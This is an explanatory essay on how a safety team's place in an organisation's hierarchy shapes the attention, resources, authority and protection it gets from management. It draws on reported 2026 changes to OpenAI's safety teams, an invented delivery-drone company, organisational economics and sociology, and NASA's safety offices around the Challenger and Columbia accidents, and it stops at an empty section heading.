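# How the reporting position of a safety team affects management support for it

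## What a reporting position is and what management support consists of

In July 2026 OpenAI named Mia Glaese vice-president of research and safety and placed its safety teams under her, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported that the head of safety systems had left the company and that his interim successor answers to Glaese.

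Many kinds of organisations make moves like this one. A safety function is the people whose job is to find, assess or limit danger from what the organisation makes or does. They include process engineers at a refinery and, at an AI developer, evaluation teams, who measure what a model can do, and red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Their reporting position is their place in the hierarchy, meaning who manages them, how far they are from the top, and what their managers have promised to deliver. Management support is what senior managers give them, and the question is whether moving a safety function changes the support it gets.

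### Positions on the organisation chart

In an invented example, a company makes delivery drones, and three senior managers report directly to its chief executive: a head of engineering, a head of finance and a general counsel, who runs the legal department. Engineering has an airframe group and a software group, each with its own manager. A safety team of twelve tests new drones before they fly over people, and its head reports to the general counsel.

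A team's reporting line is the chain of managers from the team up to the chief executive or board, each of whom sets goals, pay and budget for the one below. The drone company's safety team reports to the general counsel, who reports to the chief executive. The reporting level is the number of managers between the head of the team and the chief executive, so a larger number means a lower rank. The safety team's reporting level is one.

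A reporting line is independent if it reaches the top without passing through managers judged on output, cost or release dates. The safety team's line is independent because the general counsel's bonus does not depend on how many drones leave the factory. Independence is separate from rank. If the safety head answered to the head of engineering, the level would still be one, but every request for another week of tests would go to the person who had promised the delivery date. The chief executive also answers for sales and dates, so a line that ends with her is independent only until it reaches her. Some organisations therefore extend the line to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA (2020), notes in *The IIA's Three Lines Model* that some regulated financial institutions are legally required to have such arrangements.

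A dotted line is a secondary duty to inform or consult a manager who does not control the team's pay or budget. The drone company's safety head might have to send the head of engineering a copy of every test report. The head of engineering can then comment and complain, but cannot cut the safety team's budget or give the safety head a lower rating at the yearly appraisal.

Embedding means placing safety staff inside the units whose work they check. Suppose four of the twelve take desks in the software group and go to its daily meetings. Their reporting line stays the same if the safety head still sets their pay, but changes if the software manager does. Announcements of embedding often omit who sets pay, which matters more than where the staff sit. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reported that OpenAI gave the name "embedded assessors"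 to staff of four outside organisations late in 2026. Because these assessors work for other employers, they are a form of outside assurance, not embedded safety staff in the sense used here.

Dispersal splits one safety team among several units, so no single team keeps the whole task. If six of the drone company's safety staff join the airframe group, six join the software group and the post of safety head is left empty, the company still has twelve safety staff but no one whose job is to notice that a heavier battery disrupts the landing software.

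### Kinds of move

From the same starting point, the drone company could move its safety team in any of five ways.

| Move | What the company does | Reporting level afterwards | Independent line afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer at the same level | The safety head answers to the head of finance | 1 | No, because finance answers for cost |
| Demotion | A new compliance director comes between the safety head and the general counsel | 2 | Yes |
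| Merger with the unit it checks | The head of engineering becomes head of engineering and safety | 1 | No |
| Dispersal | The airframe and software groups take six people each | No head left to count from | No |
| Promotion | The safety head answers to the chief executive | 0 | Yes, as far as the chief executive |

The transfer takes away the team's independent reporting line, even though it looks like the mildest of these changes because nobody loses rank. The demotion looks worse on an organization chart but does not affect the team's independence. The company can demote the team just by hiring one more manager above it.

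A single announcement can combine several moves. Suppose the chief executive writes to staff that safety will "join engineering", that its head will report to the software manager, that half the team will work for the airframe manager, and that the safety head will gain a seat on the committee that approves launches. This is a merger, a demotion from level one to level two and a partial dispersal, though a committee seat like this usually comes with a promotion. OpenAI's July change was a merger with research, and whether it was also a demotion depends on whom the head of safety systems reported to before.

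Dispersal is probably the hardest for outsiders to confirm, because the staff are still employed and the old team's name may still be in use. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute in which the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

### The four parts of support

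A manager who says she supports a safety team may mean that she listens to it, funds it, lets it overrule others or protects it from them. Each kind of support leaves different evidence.

Attention is the time senior managers give to what safety staff tell them. Most of the evidence for it is in calendars and minutes, which show how often the safety head meets the chief executive, how long safety stays on the board's agenda, and how often the item is postponed to the next meeting. The number of days before a written warning is answered is perhaps a better measure than any of these, because a monthly meeting can continue for years after people have stopped listening.

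Resources are budget, staff, access to information and, at AI developers, computing power, which an evaluation team needs to run a model often enough to measure it. They are the easiest part of management support to count, but budget and headcount mean little until they are divided by the workload. Twelve people who check four drone models have more to work with than twelve people who check nine. Promises also need to be checked against use. In 2023, according to The Next Web, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, a figure that someone with access to the machine logs could have compared with the hours the team got. For information, the useful records are which systems safety staff can open themselves and how long they wait for access to the rest.

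Authority has two forms. Stop authority is the power to delay or block work until somebody has dealt with a danger, and escalation is taking an unresolved concern to a higher manager or the board. Written rules show who may stop work, who may lift the stop, and whether the person who lifts it must sign a reason. It is harder to tell how the power works in practice, because a year without a stop may mean that the work was safe or that nobody dared to stop it. Only the concerns that staff raised and then dropped would help to tell which. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors consider resources and authority together, asking whether a company's compliance programme (its arrangements for keeping to the law) is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively". The guidance is mainly for prosecutors assessing the programmes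 of companies that face criminal enforcement, but companies can also use it to assess themselves, as *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024) points out.

Protection covers pay, appraisal and job security, so that safety staff can report bad news without suffering for it. One can ask who writes their appraisals, whether their bonus depends on a launch, who can dismiss them, and how people who objected to a project fared in the next pay round compared with colleagues who did not. Dismissals are the most visible sign, but they are ambiguous. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns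 had played no part, while the researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly about risk. An outsider cannot tell from the dismissals alone whether the safety concerns played a part. It would help to know who made the decision and whether anybody outside the reporting line reviewed it.

The nearest thing to an official list of such support comes from auditing. The IIA expects a board to hire and fire the head of internal audit, approve and fund the audit plan, receive and consider the reports, and meet privately with the head of audit without management present. These duties cover protection, resources, attention and escalation. They don't include stop authority, because auditors stay independent by not making management's decisions, and holding back a product is one of those decisions. A safety team that gains the power to block a launch therefore becomes,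 to that extent, part of management, and can no longer judge the launch process with an auditor's independence.

Management support can increase in some ways while decreasing in others. After a merger with engineering, the drone company's safety head might attend the design review every week instead of every quarter and read test data on the day it arrives. But she might also need the head of engineering's consent to ground a prototype, and he might now set her pay. She would have more attention and access to information but less authority and protection. An overall score might show no change, and people who disagreed about whether support had improved could both be right. Promotion can have the reverse effect if the safety head gains the chief executive's attention and a larger budget, but designers stop inviting her team to the meetings where they make decisions.

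### The three lines model

Many organisations assign these roles by the three lines model. Operating units form the first line, which makes the product or provides the service and owns the risks that come with it. A risk function forms the second line, which gives the operating units expert help, monitors them and challenges them. Internal audit forms the third line, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board. The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in which 75% said that their organisation followed it. Schuett found no good study of whether the model reduces risk, and no sign at that time that the large technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) treats the lines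 as roles rather than organisational units, and one team may hold several. The IIA also says that the risk function is "never fully independent from management", whomever it reports to, because advice and challenge are part of how managers reach decisions.

Evaluation and red teams have no fixed place in this scheme. Schuett lists attacks on a company's own systems among the ways researchers and product managers can assess risks, which is first-line work. He counts advice on how to run a red team as second-line work, and he suggests that internal audit, the third line, could engage a red team to check whether everyone else had missed something. The same exercise can thus fall in any of the three lines, depending on who orders it and who receives the result.

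Advice on where technical safety teams belong conflicts. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that they can belong to the second line, under a chief risk officer, with a reporting line to the board or its risk committee. The profile cites Schuett for the scheme, but he thought that AI companies should arguably avoid giving safety teams this role, having observed that such teams rarely see risk management as their responsibility. Merging a safety team with research removes a check if the team was second-line, but may take away very little if it was always a research team that studied safety, in which case the company may never have had a second line.

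Hiring outsiders also does not make a red team an auditor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's published safety framework 50% on external auditing because it described red-teaming by outside firms but did not specify whether auditors would be independent. The framework scored zero on board oversight because it mentioned no risk committee.

### Two opposed expectations

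Many people expect independence and rank to protect a safety function. A safety head who reports to the board, or to a manager with no delivery date to meet, can request a delay without needing approval from someone the delay would hurt. The Next Web reports that critics of OpenAI's July change made this kind of argument, saying that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one with a separate reporting line. A similar worry arose earlier in banking. Schuett's collection of criticisms of the three lines model includes Arndorfer and Minto's argument that risk staff are often too close to the people who seek profit and may come to share their appetite for risk.

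Others expect a safety function to be more effective when it is close to the work, because distance limits what it knows. Staff who sit with the designers hear of a hazard while it is still easy to remove. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July change on these grounds. In the memo that PYMNTS quotes, he wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate, and in a statement he said that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Schuett, citing Zhivitskaya, reports a similar warning from banking, that a separate risk function may not realise it sees only what the operating units choose to show it.

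The two expectations are mostly compatible, since one is mainly about authority and protection and the other mainly about attention and information. They conflict over what happens when a safety team is merged with the unit it checks. People who favor independence expect the team to call fewer stops because it has lost the power or the nerve to call them. People who favor closeness may also expect fewer stops, but because designers now remove hazards earlier. A drop in stops therefore fits both views, and telling them apart requires knowing whether the hazards that used to cause stops are now removed during design or remain in the shipped product.

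## Why a team's place in a hierarchy should affect its support

Both expectations rest on assumptions about how attention, information, money and effort move through an organisation. Since the 1940s, economists, sociologists and management scholars have developed several of these assumptions into theories. Most of these theories suggest that a low or dependent position weakens a safety team. However, one influential theory, about the difference between holding authority and being able to use it, gives reasons to prefer closeness.

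### Attention

*Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) starts from the premise that people can think about only a few things at once. It builds on Herbert Simon's 1947 argument that organisations steer their members by controlling what they notice. Ocasio's definition of attention includes noticing a matter, interpreting it, and spending time and effort on it. Managers attend both to issues, such as problems and threats, and to answers, which are the proposals and routines they could use in response.

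Ocasio argues that what managers do depends on the issues and answers they attend to, and that these depend on the situation they are in, such as a meeting, a report or a budget request. He argues that the firm's rules, resources and relationships then determine which people and issues end up in which situation. As evidence that situations matter, he cites field experiments on littering by Robert Cialdini and his collaborators. People littered less in a clean place after seeing somebody else drop litter there, which imitation cannot explain. The researchers proposed that seeing this drew people's attention to the rule against littering. Because the experiments took place in settings such as car parks, they support the psychology more than the claims about firms.

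Suppose the drone company's safety team finds that a new battery overheats after a hard landing. If the safety head reports to the general counsel, she raises the finding at the weekly legal meeting, between a lawsuit and an insurance renewal, and people think of legal responses, such as a stronger warning in the manual. If she reports to the head of engineering, she raises it at the design review, where somebody can propose moving the battery, but the finding competes for attention with forty other defects and a delivery date. Ocasio similarly argues that a committee meeting held at a factory is likely to focus attention on production problems.

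This theory does not imply that a higher position is always better. Reporting to the chief executive helps a safety team if she makes the decisions that matter, but much less if the designers have settled them months earlier. Her time is also limited, so adding the safety head as a tenth direct subordinate leaves less of it for each. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) summarises a rule from the economist Anthony Downs that the longer the messages, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from.

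Managers' attention also depends on more than the organisation chart. Ocasio distinguishes the people who take part in a decision from the "players" who influence it, sometimes without taking part. If the chief executive asks about batteries every Monday, the general counsel will probably read the safety team's reports carefully, regardless of the team's place on the chart.

Ocasio describes his model as a preliminary set of concepts and mechanisms. It is hard to refute because it allows a firm either to adapt or to stay as it is, depending on details as small as the timing and agenda of a meeting. Its one modest prediction for a reorganisation is that the team's findings will appear on different agendas and receive different responses. This can be checked against meeting minutes.

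### Filtering between levels

A warning can also weaken as it passes up the hierarchy. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) outlined a theory, later developed in his book *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), about people in large organisations whose output has no market price. Safety staff fit this description well because their test reports are not sold. Downs assumed that such people act at least partly in their own interest. In his theory, they distort the information they pass upwards, and under common conditions the distortions accumulate from level to level instead of cancelling out. Senior managers then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

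Two of the types of official in Downs's theory illustrate how this might happen to the battery warning. A "climber", who wants promotion, tones it down because it reflects badly on his project. A "conserver", who wants security and a quiet life, waits for more data. Orders also change on the way down, so an instruction to take safety concerns seriously may reach the software group as a reminder to answer the safety team's emails.

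Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, expressed the idea mathematically, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) restate his version in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If that fraction is *a* at every step in an organisation with *n* levels, *a*ⁿ⁻¹ of the intentions at the top reach the bottom. This loss can occur without anyone acting in bad faith. Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or drawing along a chain, each working from the previous person's version. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl, it was a recognisable cat, and Bartlett observed that participants could be well satisfied with their own copies.

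The same multiplication applies to warnings on their way up. If each intermediary passes on 80% of the warnings they receive, 64% get through two intermediaries, 51% through three and 41% through four. Demoting a team from reporting level one to level two therefore loses 16 more warnings in every hundred, while demoting it from level three to level four loses only ten more, because fewer warnings reach the added intermediary.

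The constant 80% is a simplification, because managers and warnings differ. Some filtering is also useful, since a chief executive who received every test anomaly would soon stop reading them. The calculation matters for safety only if the lost warnings include serious ones. The economists Marris and Mueller disputed the underlying model in 1980, arguing that errors need not compound in this way and that monitoring could limit them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. But monitoring can help by giving a chief executive a source other than the copy, such as a phone call to the engineer who wrote the warning.

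Removing levels also has a drawback, because each manager then has more subordinates. In an example from van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, a hundred workers need three levels if each manager handles ten subordinates and four if each handles five. The flatter organisation has fewer places for a message to go wrong, but its managers have less time to understand each message.

### A second channel

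Downs concluded that leaders need duplicate channels and ways to bypass middle managers so they can check how much official reports distort information, even though such arrangements look inefficient. Suppose the drone company has grown and four managers now stand between the safety head and the chief executive. The company also lets the safety head write to the chief executive through the secretary of the board. If 41% of warnings get through the four managers, the secretary passes on 80%, and the two routes fail independently, a warning is lost only when both routes fail. The share that arrives is 1 − (1 − 0.41) × (1 − 0.80), or about 88%.

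| Arrangement | Warnings that arrive |
|---|---|
| Ordinary line with four managers | 41% |
| Ordinary line, plus an independent channel with four intermediaries | 65% |
| Ordinary line, plus an independent channel with one intermediary | 88% |
| Ordinary line, plus a channel whose one intermediary is also among the four managers and treats a warning alike in both | 80% |

Most of the gain comes from the board channel being short, since it would deliver 80% of warnings by itself. Even if the board secretary is also one of the four managers, the company does far better than with the ordinary line alone. But the ordinary line then adds nothing, because he must already have passed on every warning that gets through it.

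Even if the two channels share no people, they may not be independent, because everyone in both may dislike the same warnings. According to an analysis of intelligence failures quoted in Nautilus Institute's *New Global Disclosure Release Analyzes Intelligence Failures*, bad news tends not to travel upwards when it reflects on the people who would carry it. Suppose half the safety team's warnings are easy to act on and each intermediary passes on 95% of them, while the other half would delay a launch and each intermediary passes on only 65%, so the average is still 80%. With both channels open, 99% of the easy warnings arrive but only 71% of the launch-delaying ones. The overall figure is 85%, which is close enough to the original 88% to hide the difference. The board channel is still worth having, because the ordinary line alone would deliver just 18% of the launch-delaying warnings.

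*Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used simulations based on Williamson's model to compare dual hierarchies, mentoring and stronger ties between managers and their direct subordinates, in organisations of three to eleven levels. Such simulations can compare arrangements under stated assumptions, but whether two channels in a real company fail independently depends on the people involved. One way to investigate this is to send test messages through both channels or trace old warnings through the files.

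Neither channel helps if nobody writes the warning. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the first space shuttle accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure keeps people from knowing and understanding what others in it know, even when nobody is hiding anything. Specialists divide the work and develop their own vocabulary. A forty-page analysis becomes a one-page summary and then a line on a slide, and the reason for concern can disappear even if each shorter version is fair. If a quarter of the drone company's serious hazards never become warnings because the airframe and software groups each know only half the facts, the 88% falls to 66%.

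An independent reporting line does not solve this problem and may make it worse. According to Vaughan, overseers who are separate from the work depend on the people they oversee for information. Zhivitskaya described the same dependence in banks.

### Competition for a unit's budget

A team that reports directly to the top usually has its own entry in the company's budget. Suppose the drone company gives engineering $100 million and safety $3 million. To cut safety by $2 million, the chief executive must approve the cut. Now suppose engineering absorbs the safety team and then overspends by $2 million. The head of engineering can cover the gap with about 2% of everybody's budget or with two-thirds of the safety team's. The chief executive sees the same total either way. The safety head also loses her place in the negotiation that sets that total.

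A large unit that absorbs a safety team can also lend it engineers for a month or give it an idle test rig, resources that a small separate team would not have. Absorption may therefore leave the safety team better off in good years but vulnerable to cuts in bad ones, so a comparison of its budget over one year could show either a gain or a loss.

Research on universities supports the view that units with more power get more money. In *The bases and use of power in organizational decision making*, Salancik and Pfeffer (1974) compared the power of departments at an American university with the resources each received. They measured power through interviews with department heads and by counting seats on important committees. Power was most closely related to the ability to win outside grants and contracts, and it mattered most in dividing resources that were both scarce and important to the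 departments. Their companion paper that year, *Organizational Decision Making as a Political Process*, found that powerful departments received larger shares of the budget even after accounting for workload, national rank and the number of teaching staff.

The evidence comes from one university, and money may also create power, since a well-funded department can win more grants. If the result holds for companies, safety teams are at a disadvantage wherever they sit, because they bring in little revenue. The result also suggests that the reporting line may matter less than what the rest of the organisation needs from the team. When a regulator or a large customer won't accept drones without the safety head's signature, the sales department depends on her, and she may do well in the budget round even if she ranks low in the hierarchy.

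Salancik and Pfeffer's *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It* argues that political power helps to align an organisation with its real circumstances, while formal authority, centralised control and regulations tend to shield it from them. This is a fair criticism of formal authority when it protects a marketing department that has outlived its usefulness, but it is harder to apply to safety. After ten years without an accident, a safety team may seem to solve no problem that anybody has, and its political power will tend to decline even if its work is the reason there were no accidents. Formal authority that lasts after the team has stopped seeming useful may be what guards against a rare disaster.

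### What a manager's pay rewards

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) how a bonus for one part of a job can draw effort away from another part. In a simple version of their model, a manager divides his hours between delivery and hazards, and his effort depends only on the total. An extra hour on delivery raises his pay by *b*₁, and an extra hour on hazards raises it by *b*₂. If he cares only about pay and effort, he works on both only when *b*₁ equals *b*₂. If *b*₁ is larger, he spends every hour on delivery.

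Companies can count finished drones but not the accidents that safety work prevents. They can count safety tests, but this rewards easy tests. Without a usable measure, *b*₂ is zero, and any bonus for delivery draws effort away from reducing hazards. Holmström and Milgrom allowed for people who do some work without extra pay because they like it or think it right, and most managers presumably do not want to hurt anyone. A delivery bonus still works against that motive, and more so as the bonus grows.

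One remedy in their theory is to weaken the reward for the measurable task, even to the point of paying a fixed salary. Another is to separate the tasks, giving strong incentives to the person whose work is easy to measure and weak ones to the person whose work is hard to measure. This second remedy is the clearest argument in economics for an independent reporting line, and the drone company followed it when it originally placed safety under the general counsel.

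The argument depends on what the manager is rewarded for, and a team's place in the hierarchy is only a rough guide to that. A head of engineering on a fixed salary may protect a safety team better than a head of finance whose bonus depends on savings. Promotion can act like a bonus, so a company that removes the delivery bonus but still promotes the people who ship on time keeps some of the same incentive.

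### Formal and real authority

The case for independence assumes that a safety head with the right to stop a launch knows when to use it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Someone who has the right but lacks the facts will often approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes.

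In their model, a principal has the right to choose among projects, and an agent does the work. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither will pick one blindly. Each can make an effort to learn what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. When the principal succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. When only the agent succeeds, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because their interests overlap enough that his choice is better for her than doing nothing. She always has formal authority, but she has real authority in only a fraction *E* of cases, while the agent effectively decides in (1 − *E*) × *e* of them.

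Suppose the safety head is the principal, with a veto over every launch, and the engineers are the agent. Her team sits in the legal department and learns enough to judge 20% of proposed launches, while the engineers understand 90%. She then decides 20% of the cases, the engineers decide 72%, and in the other 8% neither side knows enough to go ahead. Despite her formal veto, in most cases she simply approves what the engineers decide.

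Now suppose the company embeds the team in engineering, where it learns enough to judge 60% of launches but loses the veto and can only advise. If the head of engineering always follows its advice, the team determines the outcome three times as often as before. If he follows it less than a third of the time, the team has lost real as well as formal authority. The choice between independence and closeness therefore depends partly on how much the team learns in each position and how often managers take its advice, both of which an organisation can estimate. An average rate of acceptance would be misleading, though, because a manager with a launch date has the strongest reason to reject the advice that would most disrupt his plans.

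Aghion and Tirole also show that a well-informed principal can discourage the agent from finding things out. The agent's knowledge gets him his preferred project only when the principal lacks knowledge of her own, so the more often she intervenes, the less reason he has to investigate. In a drone company, designers would stop looking for hazards because they expect the safety team to look. Embedding safety staff does not remove this risk, and may increase it if everyone else leaves safety to them.

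In the model, the uninformed principal says yes because the agent's project is, on average, good for her. A safety head who expects a bad launch to kill somebody may instead prefer to say no until the engineers show her that the drone is safe. If the company's rules support that default, the engineers must bring her the information, and a remote team can keep real authority without gathering every fact itself. However, this delays some safe launches, and whether senior managers tolerate the delay depends on how much they already support the safety head.

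### Whether the move is the cause

In all these theories, a team's position affects its support, but the causation can also run the other way. A chief executive who has lost interest in safety may move the team because she no longer wants to hear from it. Suppose the drone company's safety team received 10%, then 8%, then 6% of the available test-flight hours in three successive years. The company then merges the team with engineering, and its share falls to 4%. Anyone who compares only the years just before and after the merger will conclude that it cut the team's share by a third, although the share would have reached 4% anyway if the earlier decline had continued.

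Moving a safety team can also signal what management values. When staff read that safety will "join engineering", they may infer that the chief executive now cares more about delivery, and engineers may stop reporting doubtful test results before anybody's manager has changed. Promoting the safety head can have the opposite effect, even if the role gains no new powers. In both cases the announcement changes behaviour, and the new reporting line may contribute little.

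These explanations differ mainly in when support should change.

| Explanation | Before the announcement | Between announcement and transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new position reduces support | Steady | Little change | Falls as the new manager makes decisions on budget, pay and access |
| Support was already falling | Falling | Keeps falling at a similar rate | No break in the earlier trend |
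| Staff take the move as a signal | Steady | Falls quickly, including reports from staff outside the team | Depends on what leaders do next |

The dates will rarely be enough to tell the explanations apart. A new manager may start making cuts before he formally takes over, and staff may hear a rumour weeks before the announcement. Several causes can also act together, as when a chief executive who cares less about safety moves the team to a manager who then cuts its budget. Statistical studies of risk and audit staff have the same problem when they compare organisations that chose their own reporting lines.

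Moves made for reasons unrelated to the safety team give better evidence. If the general counsel retires and the company closes her department, the team may move to engineering without any earlier loss of interest in its work. A later fall in support would then be harder to attribute to an existing decline. If support returns when the team goes back to its old reporting line under the same chief executive, that also suggests the position affected support. A company that announces a move and abandons it before anyone changes manager comes close to isolating the effect of the signal the move sends, because any change in what staff say during those weeks cannot have come from the new reporting line.

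## NASA's safety offices before and after the two shuttle accidents

NASA, the US space agency, lost two space shuttles, each with seven people aboard. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth in February 2003, because insulating foam had damaged a wing during launch. After each accident, a public inquiry examined whom NASA's safety staff worked for, who paid for them and what they had said. NASA then rearranged its safety offices. The inquiries describe safety staff in several positions within one organisation in unusual detail, but the investigators already knew that each arrangement had ended in an accident.

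### Before Challenger

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, titled one chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. The day before the launch, managers at Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made them. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative. The Mission Management Team, which made the main decisions during the countdown, had no safety representative either.

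At headquarters, the Chief Engineer was responsible for safety, reliability and quality assurance, and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the shuttle hardware that the reliability and quality staff were supposed to check. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, which prepared shuttles for launch, most of the many safety and quality groups reported to supervisors responsible for that work. Johnson Space Center in Houston, which managed the programme, had plenty of safety engineers but lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware.

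NASA also cut these offices as their work grew. It declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, after four test flights, and managers apparently assumed that routine flights would need less checking. Marshall's safety office lost staff as flights increased, and headquarters went through several reorganisations and transfers. The Commission's chapter gives no headcount for Marshall, so readers can't calculate the number of staff per flight from it.

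The same chapter contains the best evidence that the safety staff missed a problem they could have found. In the first nine flights, engineers recorded one case of damage or gas leakage at the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had such a problem. Wiley Bunn, who ran reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, told the commissioners that his staff had the data but had not assembled it, and that once assembled it "just jumps off the page at you". The Rogers Commission concluded that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident.

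A dependent reporting line does not explain everything in the chapter, because an independent safety director could still have given up information that he considered unproductive. Until 1983 the centres had to report safety problems and trends to the programme's managers at Johnson. Martin Raines, Johnson's own director of safety, reliability and quality assurance, proposed ending most of this reporting and later explained that he had wanted to streamline the system. In 1984 and 1985 Marshall sent none of its monthly problem reports to the programme's managers. The only NASA employee at Johnson who received them was an engineer in the flight control division.

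A smaller reorganisation two years earlier had a clearer effect. The Space Shuttle Crew Safety Panel included engineers, project managers and astronauts from several centres, and met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 to discuss hazards to crews. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it with another safety group, which took over neither its members nor its functions. The panel's work ended although nobody had decided to end it, and the Commission found that the shuttle programme then had no focal point for flight safety.

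### A higher rank without its own money

The commissioners recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to the NASA Administrator, the highest position a safety head could have on the organisation chart. They also wanted the office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes. NASA replied that it had created the office and appointed George Rodney, formerly of the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to lead it.

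NASA had carried out only part of the recommendation, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The new safety head made policy and gave advice but had no direct authority over safety staff at the centres, who still depended on the programmes and centres for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the centres' safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. It proposed that headquarters fund them centrally, but NASA had still not done so by 2003.

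In practice, a programme "bought" safety work from a centre's safety office, and how much it could buy depended partly on its budget. It is as if the drone company's head of engineering paid the safety team by the test and could order fewer next year. The shuttle programme's manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety but had a safety staff of one. Kennedy had moved its safety and quality staff into the directorate that prepared shuttles for launch, an arrangement much like the one the Rogers Commission had criticised.

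The Board was especially concerned that the chief of Johnson's shuttle safety division was also the shuttle programme's safety manager and represented headquarters at important points in the safety process. Before each launch he organised a safety review on behalf of headquarters, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. Headquarters, the centre and the programme each appeared to have a safety representative, but one man filled all three roles, so neither of the other two roles provided a separate check if he missed a problem or had a reason to play it down.

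The Board's chapter on organisational causes documents the safety staff's dependence through budgets and job descriptions, but it does not cover who set their pay or wrote their appraisals. It is therefore better evidence about their resources and authority than about their protection.

Contracting weakened the safety offices further. From 1996 NASA handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. NASA moved from doing its own inspections ("oversight") to following the contractor's work through reviews and measurements ("insight"). It also cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. An internal review team warned in 1999 that the safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation found that NASA had no truly independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission.

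### Columbia's last flight

Film of Columbia's launch showed foam hitting the shuttle. A group of engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but the programme's managers refused. The team then had to show that the crew was in danger without pictures that might have provided the evidence. Its briefing to the engineers supporting the mission took 40 minutes, but the Mission Management Team spent only three minutes on the subject.

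Safety staff attended all three groups in 2003, whereas nobody had invited them in 1986, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were "largely silent". Most of the people who expressed worry were engineers. Staff at Johnson and at Langley Research Center in Virginia exchanged anxious e-mails about the foam, but these never reached the Mission Management Team. Rodney Rocha, a co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, also kept his concerns within local channels.

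The Board documented that the safety staff depended on programme money and that they were silent during the flight. It inferred that the dependence caused the silence, stating its belief that the safety organisation was not an effective voice because it lacked capability and resources independent of the shuttle programme. At least three other factors could explain some or all of the silence. Safety staff may have feared the consequences of objecting, known too little to object, or agreed with the managers that the foam was harmless.

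The chapter gives most support to the explanation that safety staff lacked knowledge. They could approve the engineers' analyses without checking them, or argue in a committee against people who almost always had more information and capacity to analyse it. This resembles the difference between formal and real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model. The headquarters safety office signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, but could not do the detailed analysis it needed to know when to refuse. Money is also part of this explanation, because an office with its own budget could have hired analysts. There is less evidence for fear, as the chapter quotes no safety officer who wanted to object but held back because the programme paid for his office.

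The engineers' behaviour also complicates the inference. They had technical knowledge and were worried, but did not take the matter to top management. The Board attributed this partly to their distance from the decision-makers and to rank, writing that "an employee's location in the hierarchy can encourage silence". If so, reporting level affected everyone, and giving safety staff their own budget would have solved only part of the problem. What Vaughan calls structural secrecy may be another part, since the e-mails circulated among people who each saw only a piece of the evidence.

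Not long before Columbia's last flight, Boeing, a subcontractor, transferred the work of estimating debris damage from Huntington Beach in California to Houston. In October 2002 the shuttle programme predicted that this and other transfers would increase the risk to missions until the end of 2003, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. NASA and United Space Alliance wrote a transition plan but did not complete it. Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from Huntington Beach. They applied a computer model to a piece of foam 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for, and neither they nor the managers asked the experienced engineers for help. The analysts' reporting line had little to do with this failure, since Boeing had given the Houston engineers the work before they had the knowledge to do it.

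### Schedule pressure and habit

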